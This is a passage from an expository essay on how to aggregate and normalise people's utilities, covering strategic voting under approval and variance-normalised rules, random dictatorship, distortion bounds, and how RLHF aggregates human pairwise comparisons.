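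*p*ᵢⱼ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ)

If the voter raises the grade of option *i* slightly, this sum changes in proportion to the total of *p*ᵢⱼ(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ) over all the other options *j*. This total doesn't depend on the grades the voter has already given, so the voter should give option *i* a grade of 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it is negative. The total is positive when option *i* is better than the average of its rivals, weighted by how likely a close race with each rival is.

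For example, person 2's utilities for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0.5. If a close race between C and A is twice as likely as one between C and B, the total for C is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so person 2 should give C a grade of 1. If the chances are reversed, person 2 should give C a 0. An honest grade of 0.5 is never better than both 0 and 1.

In approval voting, voters grade each option 0 or 1, to reject or approve it. Dhillon and Mertens expected relative utilitarianism to turn into approval voting if people used it to vote. *Preference intensity representation* proves a more general result for large elections. It calls a ballot extremal if it distinguishes between options and is not a mixture of other ballots. Two additive voting rules are strategically equivalent if they have the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale. A ballot with grades of 1, 0.5 and 0 is not extremal, because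 it is halfway between 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, so allowing it makes no strategic difference.

On Sen's scale, where each person's utilities add up to 1, this result gives a different voting rule. Every ballot is a mixture of ballots that give 1 to a single option and 0 to the rest. Strategic voters would therefore each support only one option, as in a plurality election.

The result doesn't extend to small electorates, where a single ballot can affect which options are close to winning. In some of these cases, a voter's only best response is a moderate grade.

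Exaggeration can leave the group worse off. In the example with five voters, suppose everyone expects a race between X and Y. The three voters who prefer X then lower Y's grade from 0.9 to 0, the other two lower X's from 0.1 to 0, and X wins by 3 to 2. On the honest grades, X totals only 3.2 and Y totals 4.7. X would also have won, by 3.2 to 2.9, if two of the three had exaggerated and everyone else had stayed honest. Honest voters in a committee can therefore lose influence to colleagues who use the ends of the scale. If a planner could detect lies, an agent able to change its own preferences would have a reason to develop extreme ones.

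### Does variance normalisation make people honest?

Variance normalisation penalises exaggeration, because pushing each grade to one end of the scale or the other increases the variance of the ballot, and the planner then shrinks all the grades on it. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in 2013 that this removes the incentive to misreport if everyone shares the same beliefs about how probable each result is. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes his result more cautiously, as resistance to lying in some circumstances when a person doesn't know what the others want.

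As we saw in the earlier model, honesty is the best policy if people's beliefs about the race match the planner's weights. With equal weights, every pair of options must therefore be equally likely to be in contention. Real voters usually know more than that. Suppose all five voters now like option V best, but also believe that only X and Y can win:

| | V | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities of each of three voters | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
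| Utilities of each of two voters | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Strategic total, zero-one scale | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Strategic total, equal variance with equal weights | 0 | 1.22 | −1.22 |

On the zero-one scale, approving V costs nothing, so everybody gives it 1 and V wins. With equal variance, a voter wants the gap between X and Y to be as large as possible. Any grade for V other than the exact midpoint would use up some of the permitted variance, so each voter grades V as average. X wins, even though everyone prefers V. (V comes second, so voters might take it more seriously next time.)

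The voters in this example agree about the race, but their beliefs don't match the planner's weights. Suppose the planner adopts their forecast and weights X and Y at almost one half each, leaving V a tiny weight. Voting honestly is then each voter's best strategy again. Everyone's standard deviation is about 0.3, and the honest totals are about 16.7 for V, 6 for X and 4 for Y. V wins easily, so the planner can make the voters honest only by using a forecast that is wrong when they vote honestly.

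The voting theorist Jameson Quinn has reportedly warned against variance normalisation for related reasons. People in real elections don't share beliefs about the result, and Quinn considers the strategic voting that a limit on squared grades encourages to be particularly bad. He also thinks a voting method should ultimately be judged by how good its results are for the voters, rather than by whether it keeps them honest. The example with V supports the first objection. The second is harder to apply here, because we can't say how good a result is for the voters as a group until we have decided how to add their utilities.

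Variance normalisation therefore removes the incentive to lie only if voters have quite special beliefs. A planner who expects people to vote strategically may do better with the zero-one scale, because approval voting at least lets voters support their favourite without making the outcome worse for themselves.

### The only completely honest rule

Could another rule make honesty the best policy whatever people believe about each other? Aanund Hylland, who also published a comment on Schmeidler and Kalai's theorem, *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (1980), answered this question in an unpublished paper of the same year. Suppose there are at least three options, each voter has von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and a unique favourite, and the rule may choose a lottery. We require two things of it:

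- No voter can ever gain by misreporting their utilities, whatever the others report.
- If everyone has the same favourite, the rule chooses that option.

Hylland proved that the rule must then be a random dictatorship, in which each voter's chance of being the dictator doesn't depend on anybody's preferences.

Random dictatorship uses no information about how strongly people feel. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and 0 to everyone else, and an eleventh option is worth 0.9 to all of them. A random dictator never chooses the eleventh option, so the expected total on the zero-one scale is 1, when the eleventh option would give 9. Armstrong's random-dictator scale allows such compromises, but people can manipulate it.

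The theorem changes when people can have several favourites. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) explains that the only reasonable strategyproof rules are then weak random dictatorships, in which the selected voter gets one of their favourites but the rule needs another way to choose among them. The best-known version puts the voters in a random order. The first voter keeps only their favourites, the second keeps their own favourites among those, and so on.

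A planner who wants to use strength of preference therefore has to accept that voters will sometimes benefit from lying. The economist Semin Kim requires only that honesty be best on average, given what each voter believes about the others. If the voters are symmetric, and the options are symmetric before anyone learns their own preferences, some rule that uses utilities meets this requirement and does better than any rule based on rankings alone. The symmetry assumption resembles the one behind variance normalisation. It is reasonable for a committee that faces unfamiliar proposals, but much less so for a general election with opinion polls.

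### What a planner loses by seeing only rankings

In most elections, voters only rank the options or choose one. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) describe a common way to measure how much total utility voters can lose as a result. We assume that voters have utilities but report only rankings that match them. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest possible ratio between the total utility of the best option and the total utility of the option the rule selects. A distortion of 2 means that the voters always get at least half of the best possible total.

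This ratio depends on how we scale the utilities. Suppose 51 of 100 voters rank X first and Y second, while the other 49 rank Y first and X last. There are ten options, and the rule selects X because a majority likes it best. The table shows how bad this choice could be:

| Scale | X's total | Y's total in the worst case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst option 0, best option 1 | 51 | almost 100 | almost 2 |
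| All ten utilities add up to 1 | about 5.1 | about 54.1 | about 10.6 |
| Any non-negative utilities | as low as we like | as high as we like | no limit |

On the zero-one scale, every member of the majority gives X a utility of 1, so X always gets more than half of the highest conceivable total. On the second scale, people who are almost indifferent between ten options give each about 0.1, so the majority's favourite may have a very low total. Without any scaling, the 49 voters could care a million times more than the others without changing anyone's ranking. The ratio of the totals also depends on where we set the zeros, although their order does not. A finite bound on distortion therefore depends partly on the chosen normalisation.

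Even with normalised utilities, rankings can omit a lot of information about total utility when no option has a majority. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) cites the classic result that every voting rule, including randomised rules, has a distortion at least proportional to the square root of the number of options.

Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the reasons that researchers give for assuming normalised utilities:

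- *Scale invariance.* Multiplying a person's utilities by a constant shouldn't change the result.
- *Share of possible happiness.* We may care about what fraction of their highest possible utility each person gets.
- *Fairness.* If each voter has one unit of utility to spread over the options, everyone has something like one vote.
- *Probability.* A utility between 0 and 1 could represent the chance that the person will like an option.
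- *Strategy.* People can't take over the sum simply by reporting enormous numbers.
- *Convenience.* Without a limit on utilities, there is little hope of proving useful guarantees.

Only the first three are reasons to think a normalised sum is the right thing to maximise, and they apply to several different scales. The argument from strategy is correct but incomplete, because people can still exaggerate within the limits.

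Aziz adds a seventh reason, which doesn't require comparing different people's utilities. Suppose a voting rule always picks an outcome with at least half of the highest normalised total. Then no other outcome could give every person at least twice as much utility and somebody more than twice as much, because its total would be more than twice as high. This conclusion holds whatever the true units are, as long as the zeros stay fixed, because changing a person's unit doesn't affect whether one outcome gives them at least twice as much utility as another.

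This is an elegant way to save a result that depends on normalisation, but the resulting guarantee is weak. If Ann and Bob divide a cake, giving Ann all of it satisfies the guarantee, because any other division would be worse for her.

### Learning from human comparisons

Developers of language models also have to combine the preferences of many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see pairs of answers and choose the better one in each. The developers fit a single reward function to all these choices and then train the model to produce answers with high rewards. They usually assume that a person chooses answer *x* over *y* with probability

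1 / (1 + e^(−β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))))

where β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. But the fitted function doesn't take into account that different people have different utilities.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* reports a 2023 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard RLHF ranks answers by their average win rate. This is essentially the Borda count, which scores an option by how often voters prefer it to the alternatives. Suppose 60% of users prefer X to Y and Y to Z, while 40% prefer Y to Z and Z to X, and everyone always chooses the answer they prefer. If all three answers appear equally often, and comparing an answer with itself counts as half a win, X wins about 57% of its comparisons and Y about 63%, so Y gets the higher reward. If X and Y each make up 45% of the answers and Z only 10%, X wins 55.5% and Y 50.5%, so X gets the higher reward even though users'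 preferences haven't changed.

Adding slightly reworded copies of Z has the same effect as showing Z more often. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proves that standard RLHF is sensitive to such copies, and corrects for this by giving similar answers less weight. In an experiment that used language models instead of human judges, adding copies changed the standard reward function significantly more than the corrected one.

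Better weights still don't recover how strongly people feel. The paper also proves that, even with unlimited comparisons, any method's result can be arbitrarily far from the average of two people's utilities for two answers. If one person nearly always chooses X and the other nearly always chooses Y, the pooled data look almost the same whether the first person cares slightly more than the second or a hundred times more.

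Gölz and colleagues limit this problem by assuming that all utilities are between 0 and 1 and that β is the same for everyone. This is weaker than zero-one normalisation, because a person's utilities don't have to span the whole range, but it still sets a common unit, 1/β. When two answers differ in utility by that amount, a person chooses the better one about 73% of the time. Someone who chooses consistently therefore counts as having stronger preferences than someone whose choices vary, although the consistent person may just be more careful.

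Under these assumptions, the distortion no longer has to grow with the number of answers, because we can infer something about how strongly people feel from the randomness in their choices. But if each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. With β = 5, the average user could get less than 40% of the best achievable utility. For large β, the distortion of RLHF is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to the original one. If the developers choose the two answers in each pair in a correlated way, the distortion of RLHF may be unbounded.

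An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, chooses a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats in a direct comparison. Gölz and colleagues show that it keeps the distortion at about β/2 in all these cases, the best possible guarantee.

These results assume that people answer honestly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers people who might not, and takes random dictatorship as its main example of a strategyproof method. A model trained this way would follow one randomly chosen user's preferences, so nobody could gain by lying. However, it might never give an answer that everyone finds almost as good as their favourite.
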